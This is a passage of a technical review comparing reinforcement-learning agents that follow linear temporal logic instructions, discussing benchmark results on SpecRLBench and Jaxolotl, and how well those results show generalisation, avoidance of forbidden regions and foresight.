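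Guo and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of alternative letters per step in LetterWorld. On plain sequences of goals, LTL2Action, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL all had lower success rates with ten steps than with two. Accumulated errors could cause such a fall even if an agent reads long formulas correctly. An agent that completes each step with a probability of 97 per cent, regardless of what follows, would complete two steps 94 per cent of the time and ten steps 74 per cent. The effect of alternatives is harder to explain. A choice of letters makes a step easier, and successful agents often finished faster, yet the success rates of LTL2Action and DeepLTL tended to fall. Unfamiliar input is a likely cause.

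Adding letters to avoid at each step considerably increased violations for every method except GenZ-LTL, whose success rate also fell. This agrees with LTL2Action's result for three sequences, where the number of bans in force at once also had a large effect.

### What a sample from the same grammar can settle

LTL2Action learnt something that carries over to new letters and greater depth. Memorisation can't explain its results on the deeper avoidance formulas. There are 479,001,600 ways to fill a six-step chain with twelve different letters, and training contained none of these formulas. The fresh samples are weaker evidence because many of the short ones will have come up in training, but an agent that had only memorised formulas would have failed on the rest.

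The scores can't distinguish an agent that has learned what "until" means from one that treats every ban as permanent, because the second agent would also succeed on the larger avoidance formulas, given enough time. More seeds or a larger sample from the same grammar wouldn't help.

An agent that consistently followed the crude rule should have done well with three sequences too, so the lower score there isn't evidence that the agent relied on the rule either. The graph network seems to have learnt something narrower, which works for one or two sequences but often fails with three.

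Researchers could use an agent's speed to test whether it stops observing a ban once the ban ends, but they would need to know how fast the agent could have been. Guo and colleagues computed the shortest routes for their LetterWorld sequences and found that every method took longer than necessary on sequences with bans. If they also computed the shortest routes that treat every ban as permanent, they could check which set of routes an agent's paths resemble.

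## Comparisons on hand-written sets of unseen formulas

A generator can only produce formulas that its grammar allows, so researchers also write test formulas by hand. This lets them combine operators in ways that no training formula did and specify exactly what an agent has to do. However, the lists are short and reflect the researchers' choices.

Jackermeier and Abate wrote one hand-written list of formulas to test DeepLTL in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. *One Subgoal at a Time* has its own list, on which GenZ-LTL outperformed earlier methods. Each list accompanied a new method. SpecRLBench and Jaxolotl are more useful for comparing methods because each runs at least five on the same formulas.

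### The formulas in SpecRLBench

For each world, Guo and colleagues list five formulas that they call in-distribution and five that they call out-of-distribution. One of the in-distribution formulas for LetterWorld is

¬(a ∨ b) U (c ∧ (¬(d ∨ e) U f)).

The agent has to reach c without touching a or b, and then reach f without touching d or e. An out-of-distribution formula for the same world is

¬b U ((c ∨ d) ∧ (¬e U (f ∧ F (g ∧ (¬h U (i ∧ F l)))))).

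Here the agent must reach c or d without touching b, then f without touching e. Later it must reach g, go from there to i without touching h, and finish at l.

ZoneEnv has only four colours, so its long formulas reuse them:

¬(yellow ∨ magenta) U (blue ∧ (¬yellow U (green ∧ F (magenta ∧ (¬green U (yellow ∧ F blue)))))).

The robot must enter blue before it touches yellow or magenta, and then green before it touches yellow. Later it must go to magenta, from there to yellow without touching green, and finally to blue again.

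Guo and colleagues define in-distribution formulas as samples from the distribution used in training, but the five methods they compare do not share a training distribution. GCRL-LTL trains on single propositions and GenZ-LTL on single subgoals, so neither trains on formulas. LTL2Action does, but neither of its two original grammars can produce any of the five in-distribution formulas for LetterWorld, because each formula either bans two letters at once or mixes U with F. Unless Guo and colleagues replaced LTL2Action's formula generator, even the in-distribution formulas were outside its training grammar.

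The out-of-distribution formulas are also longer. Each requires five visits to letters or colours, while the in-distribution formulas require two or three, 2.6 on average.

### Success and violation rates

The table gives the rates for LetterWorld, ZoneEnv with the point robot, and the robot arm with formulas that concern only its gripper. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 100 episodes per run. "In" and "out" stand for the in-distribution and out-of-distribution lists.

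| World | Method | Success: in | Success: out | Violation: in | Violation: out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| | GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| | RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| | DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ZoneEnv | LTL2Action | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| | GCRL-LTL | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
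| | RAD-embeddings | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| | DeepLTL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| | GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Robot arm | LTL2Action | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| | GCRL-LTL | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| | RAD-embeddings | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | DeepLTL | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | GenZ-LTL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Nearly every success rate is lower on the second list. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the limited range of tasks in training, which leaves the agents unprepared for new automaton structures and longer sequences of subgoals.

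The two rates do not add up to 1 because the remaining episodes ran out of time. In LetterWorld, DeepLTL broke a ban in 3 per cent of episodes on both lists, so the drop in its success rate came entirely from timeouts, which rose from 14 to 27 per cent. Its successful runs on the longer formulas took 14 moves on average, so an agent that reaches the 75-move limit has probably got stuck. LTL2Action's failures in LetterWorld were also mostly timeouts, which occurred in 76 per cent of episodes on the second list.

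### Longer formulas or unfamiliar ones

The out-of-distribution formulas in the table are about twice as long as the familiar ones, so they may be harder at least partly because of their length. An agent that sometimes gets stuck or makes a mistake has more chances to do so in a longer task.

Longer tasks alone could explain why DeepLTL's success rate in LetterWorld fell from 0.83 on the first list to 0.70 on the second, according to a rough calculation from the published figures that Guo and colleagues did not make. The calculation assumes that an agent has the same small chance of failing at every step, whatever the formula, so a success rate of p falls to pʳ when a task takes r times as many steps. DeepLTL's successful runs averaged 7.32 steps on the first list and 14.30 on the second, so r is 1.95, and raising 0.83 to that power gives 0.69.

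The next table repeats the calculation for the other methods and worlds.

| Method | LetterWorld: predicted | LetterWorld: observed | ZoneEnv: predicted | ZoneEnv: observed | Arm: predicted | Arm: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.04 | – | 0.00 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
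| DeepLTL | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, length alone explains the drop in performance in all three worlds. This fits their designs, in which the policy receives a new combination of operators only as more steps of a familiar kind.

LTL2Action fell much further than its longer runs would predict. Unfamiliar structure is the obvious explanation, because its network takes the formula itself as input. The letters cannot be the cause, since all twelve appeared in training, and size is an unlikely one, because LTL2Action scored 0.98 on six-step chains in Vaezipoor and colleagues' experiments. However, it may also have trained less well in the later comparisons. When Jackermeier and colleagues retrained it, it satisfied one of Jaxolotl's formulas, ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U (d ∧ (¬e U f)))), in only 52 per cent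 of episodes, plus or minus 20 percentage points, although that formula is a three-step chain from the original avoidance grammar. An agent that does poorly on the kind of formula it was trained on will also do poorly on others, whether or not it has learned how "until" works.

One weakness of the calculation is that Guo and colleagues average steps over successful episodes only. LTL2Action's figure for the longer LetterWorld formulas therefore comes from about one episode in a hundred, and for the arm there were no successes to average. The number of required visits doesn't depend on which runs succeeded, so dividing 5 by 2.6 gives a second estimate of r, 1.92. This value predicts 0.36 for LTL2Action in LetterWorld, 0.59 for GCRL-LTL, 0.83 for RAD-embeddings, 0.70 for DeepLTL and 0.96 for GenZ-LTL. The pattern is the same, but LTL2Action's shortfall is larger.

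The close match for DeepLTL is partly luck. Its first success rate is 0.83 ± 0.07, so the prediction could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.81. Opposing effects could also cancel out, for example if the second list were slightly easier per step but also confusing.

Assuming a constant chance of failure per step predicts the ZoneEnv results less well. GCRL-LTL and RAD-embeddings did worse there than predicted, probably because the assumption ignores the time limit. Their successful runs on the second list took over 700 of the 1,000 permitted steps, against 565 for DeepLTL and 499 for GenZ-LTL. Timeouts rose from 6 to 26 per cent for GCRL-LTL and from 2 to 16 per cent for RAD-embeddings. RAD-embeddings shows the same pattern with the arm, where it was the slowest method with any successes on the second list and ran out of time in 23 per cent of episodes. These shortfalls may therefore come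 from slow movement, although an agent that is unsure of its task might also move slowly.

A cleaner test would hold length constant by comparing each five-visit formula with a five-visit formula of a familiar type in the same layouts. Any remaining gap would then be due to structure.

### Letters that never change roles, and colours that do

None of the ten finite-horizon formulas for LetterWorld contains the same letter twice. Given enough time, an agent could therefore satisfy all of them by treating every ban as permanent, as it could with the original avoidance grammar. Although the hand-written formulas have new structures, GenZ-LTL's score of 0.94 and DeepLTL's 0.70 in LetterWorld are not evidence that either agent can recognize when a ban ends.

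The formulas for ZoneEnv are better in this respect, perhaps only because there are just four colours to use. Each of the five out-of-distribution formulas forbids at least one colour at one point and requires it at another. An agent that treated bans as permanent would fail all five. In three of them, including the example above, a colour is first a goal and later forbidden, which is the harder pattern.

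Four of the five methods satisfied these formulas in 63 to 96 per cent of episodes, so they cannot have been following the crude rule. GCRL-LTL, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL owe much of their success to programs that work out which colours matter at each stage. RAD-embeddings, which succeeded in 69 per cent of episodes, is better evidence of what a network can do, because its policy receives an encoding of the automaton and has to work out the next target itself. However, its network never has to interpret ¬, because the translator has already turned each ban into arrows between the automaton's states.

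LTL2Action, the only one of the five that reads the formula, scored 0.04. It did no better in LetterWorld, where treating bans as permanent would have worked, so that mistake probably doesn't explain the low score.

### Keeping to prohibitions

An agent that misses a target can try again, but one that enters a forbidden zone usually cannot undo the violation. A success rate does not distinguish between these failures. If two agents both succeed in 70 per cent of episodes, one may spend the rest wandering harmlessly while the other enters forbidden zones. On the longer formulas in ZoneEnv, RAD-embeddings and DeepLTL had similar success rates and similar violation rates, at 15 and 13 per cent respectively. GenZ-LTL's violation rate was 1 per cent.

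Violations rise for most methods when a formula bans more letters at once, as Guo and colleagues found in LetterWorld. Infinite-horizon tasks put further strain on avoidance, because the agent has to respect a permanent ban while it keeps working. Guo and colleagues wrote three kinds:

- Response tasks, in which a visit to one place creates a duty to visit another. In ZoneEnv, (G F blue) ∧ G (blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) requires the robot to keep returning to blue, to go to green after each visit, and never to enter yellow or magenta.
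- Recurrence tasks, in which the agent has to visit several places again and again. In LetterWorld there are five letters to keep visiting and six that are permanently forbidden.
- Persistence tasks, in which the robot has to reach one colour and stay there while avoiding the other three.

The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent broke a ban. LTL2Action and RAD-embeddings are missing because they do not support infinite-horizon tasks.

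| World and task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, response | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| LetterWorld, recurrence | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| ZoneEnv, response | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| ZoneEnv, recurrence | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| ZoneEnv, persistence | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Arm, response | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Arm, recurrence | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Arm, persistence | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

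DeepLTL violated a prohibition in 3 per cent of finite LetterWorld episodes and in 21 and 37 per cent of infinite-horizon ones. The increase may be partly due to longer episodes. If the risk per step is constant, doubling the episode length raises a violation rate of 37 per cent to 60 per cent, so the absolute figures depend on episode length. In ZoneEnv's persistence tasks, GenZ-LTL averaged 8,042 visits to accepting states. An agent can make at most one such visit per step, so those episodes must have been far longer than the usual 1,000 steps.

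Exposure may be only one of the causes. The recurrence formulas in LetterWorld ban six letters at once, twice the maximum at any step in Jackermeier and Abate's training of DeepLTL. The response formulas permanently ban four, and DeepLTL violates them less often. Another explanation, from Guo and colleagues, is that GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL handle bans with thresholds, and a threshold that suits one formula may not suit another. GenZ-LTL instead trains with avoidance as a constraint, and its observation reduction presents six forbidden letters to the policy in the same way as one. The results don't show how much each of these two features helps.

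An agent can keep its violation rate low by doing very little, so it also matters how much of the task it completed. In LetterWorld's response tasks, GenZ-LTL had the lowest violation rate and also visited accepting states most often, averaging 60 visits per violation-free episode against 26 for DeepLTL and 6 for GCRL-LTL. In the arm's persistence tasks, GenZ-LTL had no violations but averaged only one accepting visit per episode, and neither of the other methods reached two. All three apparently failed to hold the gripper in place, which makes GenZ-LTL's violation rate of zero much less impressive.

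### One formula for two robots

Guo and colleagues' joint formulas for several robots in ZoneEnv include this one:

F ((blue₀ ∧ blue₁) ∧ (¬(magenta₀ ∨ magenta₁) U ((yellow₀ ∧ yellow₁) ∧ F (green₀ ∧ green₁)))).

Robots 0 and 1 have to meet in blue, then meet in yellow without either of them having touched magenta on the way, and finally meet in green. (A "meeting" only requires both robots to be in zones of the same colour.)

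Guo and colleagues gave each robot a policy trained without the other robots, so no agent had trained for the joint task. They took the shortest path through the automaton for the joint formula and split each step of that path between the robots. A central program tracked the overall task, and collisions did not count.

| Type of formula | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
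| Shared meetings | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

The figures are success rates. Violations were rare in the meeting tasks, at 4 per cent or less, so most failures were timeouts. The policies cannot communicate, and a robot that has arrived has no information about whether to wait for the other. Guo and colleagues say that some tasks would need communication or policies designed for coordination. Success on the separate tasks shows that policies can be reused for joint formulas when a program divides the work, but it adds little evidence about language, since each policy still receives a single robot's subgoals.

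### Jaxolotl's formulas and protocol

Jaxolotl has ten finite-horizon formulas for each of its four main worlds. Jackermeier and colleagues took most of those for LetterWorld, ZoneEnv and Warehouse from earlier papers and added harder ones. The formulas for FrankaZoneEnv are new, and one of them is a sequence through all eight colours. One of the Warehouse formulas is

F (vase ∧ A ∧ (A U (¬vase ∧ A))).

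The robot has to carry a vase into region A and put it down there before leaving the region.

Jackermeier and colleagues used ten agents per method and 512 episodes per formula. They averaged each agent's results over the formulas, then calculated the overall mean and its 95 per cent confidence interval from the ten averages.

They also chose the ordinary mean over the median, which would ignore a few very hard formulas. In LetterWorld, for example, DeepLTL satisfied most of the ten formulas almost every time, and its median success rate is about 0.96, but it did much worse on four, which lowers the mean to 0.87.

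| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | FrankaZoneEnv | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.42 ± 0.03 | 0.43 ± 0.03 | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.34 ± 0.09 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.27 | – |
| DeepLTL | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.17 | 0.80 ± 0.09 |
| SemLTL | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.05 | 0.83 ± 0.04 |
| StructLTL | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.94 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
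| GenZ-LTL, full observation | 0.93 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.84 ± 0.12 |
| GenZ-LTL, observation reduction | 0.99 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | – |

GenZ-LTL with observation reduction has the best score in every environment where it can run. Its hand-written reduction function raises the score by 6 percentage points in LetterWorld, 4 in ZoneEnv and 55 in FrankaZoneEnv. Without this function, the policy has to learn which part of the observation belongs to which colour, and in FrankaZoneEnv it does no better than most other methods. The method's success in FrankaZoneEnv therefore depends heavily on code that a person wrote for that environment. The reduction cannot be used in Warehouse because "carrying a vase" and "in region A" do not come from sensors of the same kind.

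Among the general methods, which need no such function, StructLTL leads in the two harder worlds, FrankaZoneEnv and Warehouse. Its lead in FrankaZoneEnv is very large. In Warehouse it is clearly ahead of DeepLTL and SemLTL, but the interval for GenZ-LTL with the full observation just reaches StructLTL's score. In LetterWorld and ZoneEnv, StructLTL is close to the other good methods and slightly behind the best of them.

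The wide intervals in FrankaZoneEnv suggest that training was unreliable. GCRL-LTL's success rate was 0.55 ± 0.27, which for ten agents corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.38, so some agents must have succeeded often and others almost never. All ten faced the same formulas and used the same search, so the formulas cannot explain the difference. DeepLTL and the full-observation version of GenZ-LTL also varied a lot. SemLTL's average was almost the same as DeepLTL's, but its agents were consistently mediocre, which suggests a different problem.

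For infinite-horizon tasks, Jackermeier and colleagues counted how many accepting cycles an agent completed in a fixed-length episode. The table separates tasks in which the agent must keep visiting places ("recurring") from those in which it must keep a condition true ("staying").

| Method | LetterWorld: recurring | ZoneEnv: recurring | FrankaZoneEnv: recurring | Warehouse: recurring | ZoneEnv: staying | Warehouse: staying |
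|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCRL-LTL | 8.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 | – | 30 | – |
| DeepLTL | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 | 540 | 618 |
| SemLTL | 4.2 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 0.2 | 533 | 674 |
| StructLTL | 5.5 | 3.7 | 15.3 | 3.1 | 573 | 810 |
| GenZ-LTL, full observation | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 322 | 103 |
| GenZ-LTL, observation reduction | 8.2 | 6.5 | 35.0 | – | 492 | – |

GCRL-LTL is second best at recurring tasks in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv but does very poorly at staying tasks, because its policy is trained only to reach a proposition, not to remain there. DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL all train on staying tasks and do much better at them. An agent may therefore do well on G F a and badly on F G a, which has the same symbols in a different order, even if it interprets both formulas correctly.

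Jaxolotl's measures do not separate violations from timeouts. An agent with a success rate of 0.80 in Warehouse may have failed the other runs by carrying crates where it must not or by being too slow, so SpecRLBench remains the better source on avoidance.

### Scores from different papers

Scores on SpecRLBench and Jaxolotl cannot be compared directly. DeepLTL satisfied 95 per cent of SpecRLBench's out-of-distribution tasks for the robot arm but 51 per cent of Jaxolotl's tasks in FrankaZoneEnv. Both environments contain an arm and coloured regions, but SpecRLBench's formulas use four colours and FrankaZoneEnv has eight by default. In LetterWorld, even the ranking differs, with DeepLTL beating GCRL-LTL on both of SpecRLBench's lists but losing to it on Jaxolotl's.

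Guo and colleagues trained every agent for 15 million steps, and Jackermeier and colleagues used 20 million in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv. The formulas, the details of the worlds and the training settings also differ. On infinite-horizon tasks in LetterWorld, GenZ-LTL made 50 to 60 accepting visits in SpecRLBench and completed 8.2 cycles in Jaxolotl, a difference that reflects how the researchers set up and scored the tasks.

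Differences in code are probably a minor cause, at least in ZoneEnv, where Jaxolotl's versions of the six methods closely matched the reference scores on DeepLTL's original list. For four methods, those scores came from new runs of the official code. The scores for LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL came from Jackermeier and Abate's paper, so the check on those two methods relies on that paper's training runs.

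The lists are so short that a single formula can noticeably change an average. DeepLTL's average in LetterWorld would have been 0.91 instead of 0.87 if Jackermeier and colleagues had left out the formula on which it did worst. That difference is four times the margin of ± 0.01. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that current methods could fail on more diverse formulas, and Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge that some results may depend on the families of tasks they chose.

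Both teams also included their own methods in the comparison. SpecRLBench's four authors developed GenZ-LTL, which came first in all three of the benchmark's worlds. Jaxolotl's authors include developers of DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL. There is no sign that either team deliberately favored its own methods when choosing formulas, but people who have spent years on one approach will tend to think of the tasks it was built for.

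A rival team tested GenZ-LTL in Jaxolotl, and it again came first wherever observation reduction was possible. No rival team has yet tested StructLTL's lead, which is largest in FrankaZoneEnv, where Jackermeier and colleagues wrote all the formulas, and in Warehouse, which was introduced together with StructLTL.

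## Worlds in which an early choice depends on a later goal

In LetterWorld and the standard ZoneEnv, an agent that ignores its later goals usually just takes longer to finish, which helps explain how GenZ-LTL can lead on both despite being myopic. To test whether agents plan ahead, researchers have built worlds where an early choice can't be undone and only a later goal determines which choice is right.

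### Doors that lock behind the agent

Vaezipoor and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small two-room grid world. Both rooms contain a blue square, and one also contains a red square and the other a green one. Each room's door locks once the agent enters, so the agent can visit only one room per episode. The task is either F (blue ∧ F red) or F (blue ∧ F green), with equal probability.

A myopic agent receives "reach blue" in both cases. Let p be the probability that it enters the room with the red square. Its input is the same for both tasks, so p is the same too. If it does everything else perfectly, its chance of success is

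½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½.

The result doesn't depend on p, so neither more training nor a larger network would help. Once the agent has touched blue, its instruction changes to "reach red" or "reach green", but by then it may be in the wrong room. The success rate is 50 per cent because half the tasks end in red and half in green. If 80 per cent ended in red, an agent that always entered the red room would succeed 80 per cent of the time.

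LTL2Action's agent, which reads the whole remaining formula, earned the maximum reward in this world. Vaezipoor and colleagues did not find that myopic agents generalised better in their experiments. They concede that a policy for whole formulas is harder to learn than one for single propositions, so one might expect that result, and GenZ-LTL's later scores are closer to it.

### Two conveyor belts

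*Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* introduced a similar world, later named ConveyorWorld, with one-way conveyor belts instead of doors. The agent has to pick up a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Each belt leads to a room with a parcel, but only one room has the right tool. SemLTL quickly learnt to choose the correct belt.

The same experiment also tested SemLTL with part of its input removed. SemLTL describes the remaining task to its policy as a list of numbers. Some of them measure how much each proposition would advance the task if it became true now. These are identical for the two tasks, since in both the parcel helps and the tools do nothing yet. Other numbers, which the paper calls "propositional attention", concern pairs of propositions. For the pair parcel and hammer, the number measures how far the task will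 depend on the hammer once the agent has the parcel. Without the numbers for pairs, SemLTL's success rate fell to 50 per cent. Its policy still received an encoding of the whole formula, but the encoding no longer showed which tool the task would require after the parcel.

### Up to thirty-two goals ahead

Jackermeier and colleagues simplified ConveyorWorld to find out how far ahead each method can look. In their version, the agent enters one of two belts on its first step and cannot leave it. The task is a chain of k goals,

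F (p₁ ∧ F (p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₖ)).

The first k − 1 goals lie in order along both belts. The last goal is a or b with equal probability, and a is only in room A and b only in room B. The current subgoal determines the correct belt when k is 1, but when k is 32 the agent has to choose based on a goal that comes after 31 others.

GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL succeeded in 50 per cent of episodes at every tested k above 1. GCRL-LTL's planner scores complete sequences of goals, but the method still fails because its policy receives only p₁, which is on both belts. LTL2Action, DeepLTL, SemLTL and StructLTL generally kept high success rates up to k = 32.

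LTL2Action could do this because its encoder used more rounds of message passing than usual. The k-th goal is 2k − 1 edges from the root of the formula's syntax tree, so with the usual eight rounds, the policy's summary of the formula would include at most four goals. On longer chains, the agent would be no better informed than a myopic one. Jackermeier and colleagues used 2k + 1 rounds, which is 65 for k = 32.

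Success at k = 32 is a modest result, because the agent makes only one decision that matters and each k has only two formulas. The network sizes also vary with k, so each k apparently had its own agent, trained and tested on the same two formulas. The locking-doors world and the original parcel task also have only two formulas. These experiments can show that a policy uses a later goal, but not that it can do so for an unseen instruction.

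### When the agent also has to find its way

Jackermeier and colleagues also extended the original ConveyorWorld to chains of k goals, with k from one to ten. The agent has to cross a starting room to reach the belts, then find each goal's square in the room where it arrives. It receives no reward until it has visited all k goals in order. The methods that read the whole task did much worse as k increased.

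Jackermeier and colleagues attribute the decline to exploration and credit assignment. These methods can represent the ten or so goals, since they coped with 32 in the simplified world.

Exploration is the problem of finding a first reward. In the simplified world, an untrained agent that picks a belt at random succeeds half the time, whatever k is. In the original, it has to complete the whole chain by luck. If it had a one-in-three chance of reaching each next goal in time, it would complete two goals in one of every 9 episodes and ten goals in one of every 59,049.

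Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to the reward. The agent chooses its belt early and may make dozens of moves before the reward arrives. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a success after 50 moves is worth only about 0.005 at the start. The learning algorithm has to learn from this small value that the choice of belt mattered, and that the right choice depends on the last letter of the formula.

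The training runs ended in three ways. Some agents solved the task every time, others always entered the same room, and the rest never learnt to earn any reward, for example because they stayed in the starting room. As k increased, the outcome generally shifted from the first to the second and then to the third.

An agent can easily learn to choose the same room every time. Suppose it has learnt to complete the chain in room A but not in room B. When the last goal is b, it fails in A, but at first it would fail in B too, so it has little reason to change belts. Its success rate is 50 per cent, the same as a myopic agent's, even though its input contains the last goal. An average of 50 per cent could also come from a mixture of agents that solve the task and agents that never leave the starting room, so the average alone doesn't show whether a method can plan ahead.

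Training in stages didn't help. Many of the agents failed even in the first stage, where they only had to reach the final goal and had no long chain to plan for.

### Purple zones that remove green ones

ZoneEnv-NM, from the paper that introduced StructLTL, tests foresight in continuous space. It works like ZoneEnv except that entering a purple zone removes every green zone for the rest of the episode. A robot that still needs to reach green must stay out of purple, even if the formula doesn't forbid it. Jackermeier and colleagues tested all six methods on ten formulas.

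| Method | Success rate | Does the policy receive later goals? |
|---|---|---|
| StructLTL | 92.7% | Yes |
| DeepLTL | 83.6% | Yes |
| GenZ-LTL | 70.0% | No |
| SemLTL | 67.5% | Yes |
| GCRL-LTL | 66.9% | No |
| LTL2Action | 44.2% | Yes |

The two myopic methods score well above 50 per cent, but their scores aren't evidence of foresight, because the ten formulas differ in how much foresight they require.

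Three of the formulas don't require green. One is F (red ∨ green) ∧ F yellow ∧ F purple, where the agent can visit red instead. Another, ¬green U ((red ∨ purple) ∧ (¬green U yellow)), forbids green until the task is done, so entering purple makes the task easier by removing the forbidden zones.

Two more formulas require green but need no planning beyond the current subgoal. The formula ¬(purple ∨ yellow) U (red ∧ F green) forbids entering purple until the robot reaches red. After that, green is the current goal, and a policy that has practised reaching green in this world can learn that entering purple makes green disappear.

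The other five do require foresight. The formula F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red allows the robot to visit the colours in any order, but in this world it has to visit green before purple. GenZ-LTL chooses whichever subgoal looks best by itself, which will often be purple. An agent with no foresight would score 75 per cent if it always satisfied the first five formulas and satisfied the other five half the time. Jackermeier and colleagues report only averages for ZoneEnv-NM, so readers can't check which formulas caused the failures.

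GenZ-LTL may also have failed because of its usual observation reduction. With it, a robot whose subgoal is "reach green, avoid red" can't detect purple zones and may drive through one on the way. Even a myopic policy could avoid this mistake if it had the full set of readings.

### Why SemLTL did no better than the myopic methods

SemLTL's policy receives information about the whole task, yet its score is close to GCRL-LTL's. Jackermeier and colleagues conclude that a policy must also learn to use this information.

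SemLTL's input contains this information. For F purple ∧ F green ∧ F yellow ∧ F red, the numbers for pairs of propositions encode that the task will still depend on green after a visit to purple. But the numbers for immediate progress are the same for all four colours, so purple looks as useful as any other. The policy has to learn from experience that, in this case, the apparent progress ruins the task.

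In DeepLTL and StructLTL, a search that uses a value function helps with this decision. Sequences with purple before green always fail, so an accurate value function scores them low. SemLTL does no search when it acts, so its policy has to make the decision alone. The better results of DeepLTL and StructLTL therefore reflect both what their policies learnt and how the search uses their value functions.

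SemLTL's low score also partly reflects a general weakness, since it trailed both myopic methods on Jaxolotl's ordinary ZoneEnv formulas. Its success rate is about 15 percentage points lower in ZoneEnv-NM than in ZoneEnv, while GenZ-LTL's is 30 points lower and GCRL-LTL's 26. This comparison is rough because the two sets of formulas differ, but it suggests that SemLTL has learnt some foresight. LTL2Action scored about the same in both worlds, but it did not converge easily in training, so its result is weak evidence on whether reading the formula helps an agent to plan.

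### One symbol is enough

All of these tests can detect an agent that ignores later goals, but an agent can pass them without understanding the order of those goals. In ConveyorWorld, the agent only needs to notice whether a or b occurs anywhere in the formula. It could receive the letters in alphabetical order, with no operators, and still choose the right belt every time. For such an agent, k = 32 is hardly more difficult than k = 2. It still has to visit the goals in order, but in the simplified world the belt ensures that it does.

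A similar rule works in ZoneEnv-NM, where the robot stays out of purple as long as "green" occurs anywhere in the remaining formula. The robot can still satisfy each of the ten formulas under this rule. In the three that don't require green, it can satisfy or remove the part that mentions green without entering purple. In the three that require both colours, the rule makes the robot finish with green before entering purple, which is the only order that works.

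A programmer could therefore make up for a myopic agent's lack of foresight by adding purple to its list of things to avoid whenever the formula still mentions green. The agent would still have no information about what comes after its current subgoal.

In ZoneEnv-NM, F (purple ∧ F green) is impossible, so any feasible task that requires one visit to each colour must have green first. An agent never has to read the order of the two colours from the formula, so adding more formulas wouldn't solve the problem.

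The difference between StructLTL's 92.7 per cent and GenZ-LTL's 70.0 per cent is still meaningful. StructLTL's agent changes what it does now because of something it will need later, which GenZ-LTL's policy cannot do. But the agent could be responding to the presence of a symbol rather than to the symbol's place in a sequence.

### A world in which order decides the first move

A small change to the simplified ConveyorWorld would test order directly. Both belts would carry the agent past the same three goals, but in the order p, a, b on the first belt and p, b, a on the second. The agent would pass each goal once and could not go back.

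| Task | First belt: p, a, b | Second belt: p, b, a |
|---|---|---|
| F (p ∧ F (a ∧ F b)) | Succeeds | Fails |
| F (p ∧ F (b ∧ F a)) | Fails | Succeeds |
| F (p ∧ (¬a U b)) | Fails | Succeeds |

The first two tasks contain the same letters and operators and begin with the same subgoal, but require different belts. If the two tasks are equally likely, a myopic agent will succeed half the time, and so will an agent whose choice depends only on which letters occur.

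SemLTL should also be limited to 50 per cent on these two tasks. Its numbers for pairs of propositions come from "obligation sets", whose propositions would satisfy the formula if they were all true at every step, so the sets don't record order. After p, both tasks need a and b, so their obligation sets are the same, as are the numbers for immediate progress and the measures of the formula's size. By the definitions in the SemLTL paper, the policy would therefore receive identical descriptions of the two tasks when it chooses a belt. DeepLTL and StructLTL receive the goals as a sequence, and LTL2Action receives the syntax tree, so their inputs do distinguish the tasks.

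The first and third tasks test whether an agent responds to operators. Both mention p, a and b in that order, but the third requires b before a. An agent that visits letters in written order would choose the wrong belt in the third task. This comparison is most informative for LTL2Action, because in DeepLTL and StructLTL a translator has already interpreted the "until".

With only three tasks, an agent could memorise the right belt for each. A better version would draw two letters from a larger alphabet in every episode, show the agent the order on each belt, and swap the belts at random. For some pairs, training would include only one order, such as d then c, and the test would ask for c then d. An agent that guessed would be right half the time, while one that recognised the pair only by its letters would look for the order it had practised and choose the wrong belt almost every time.

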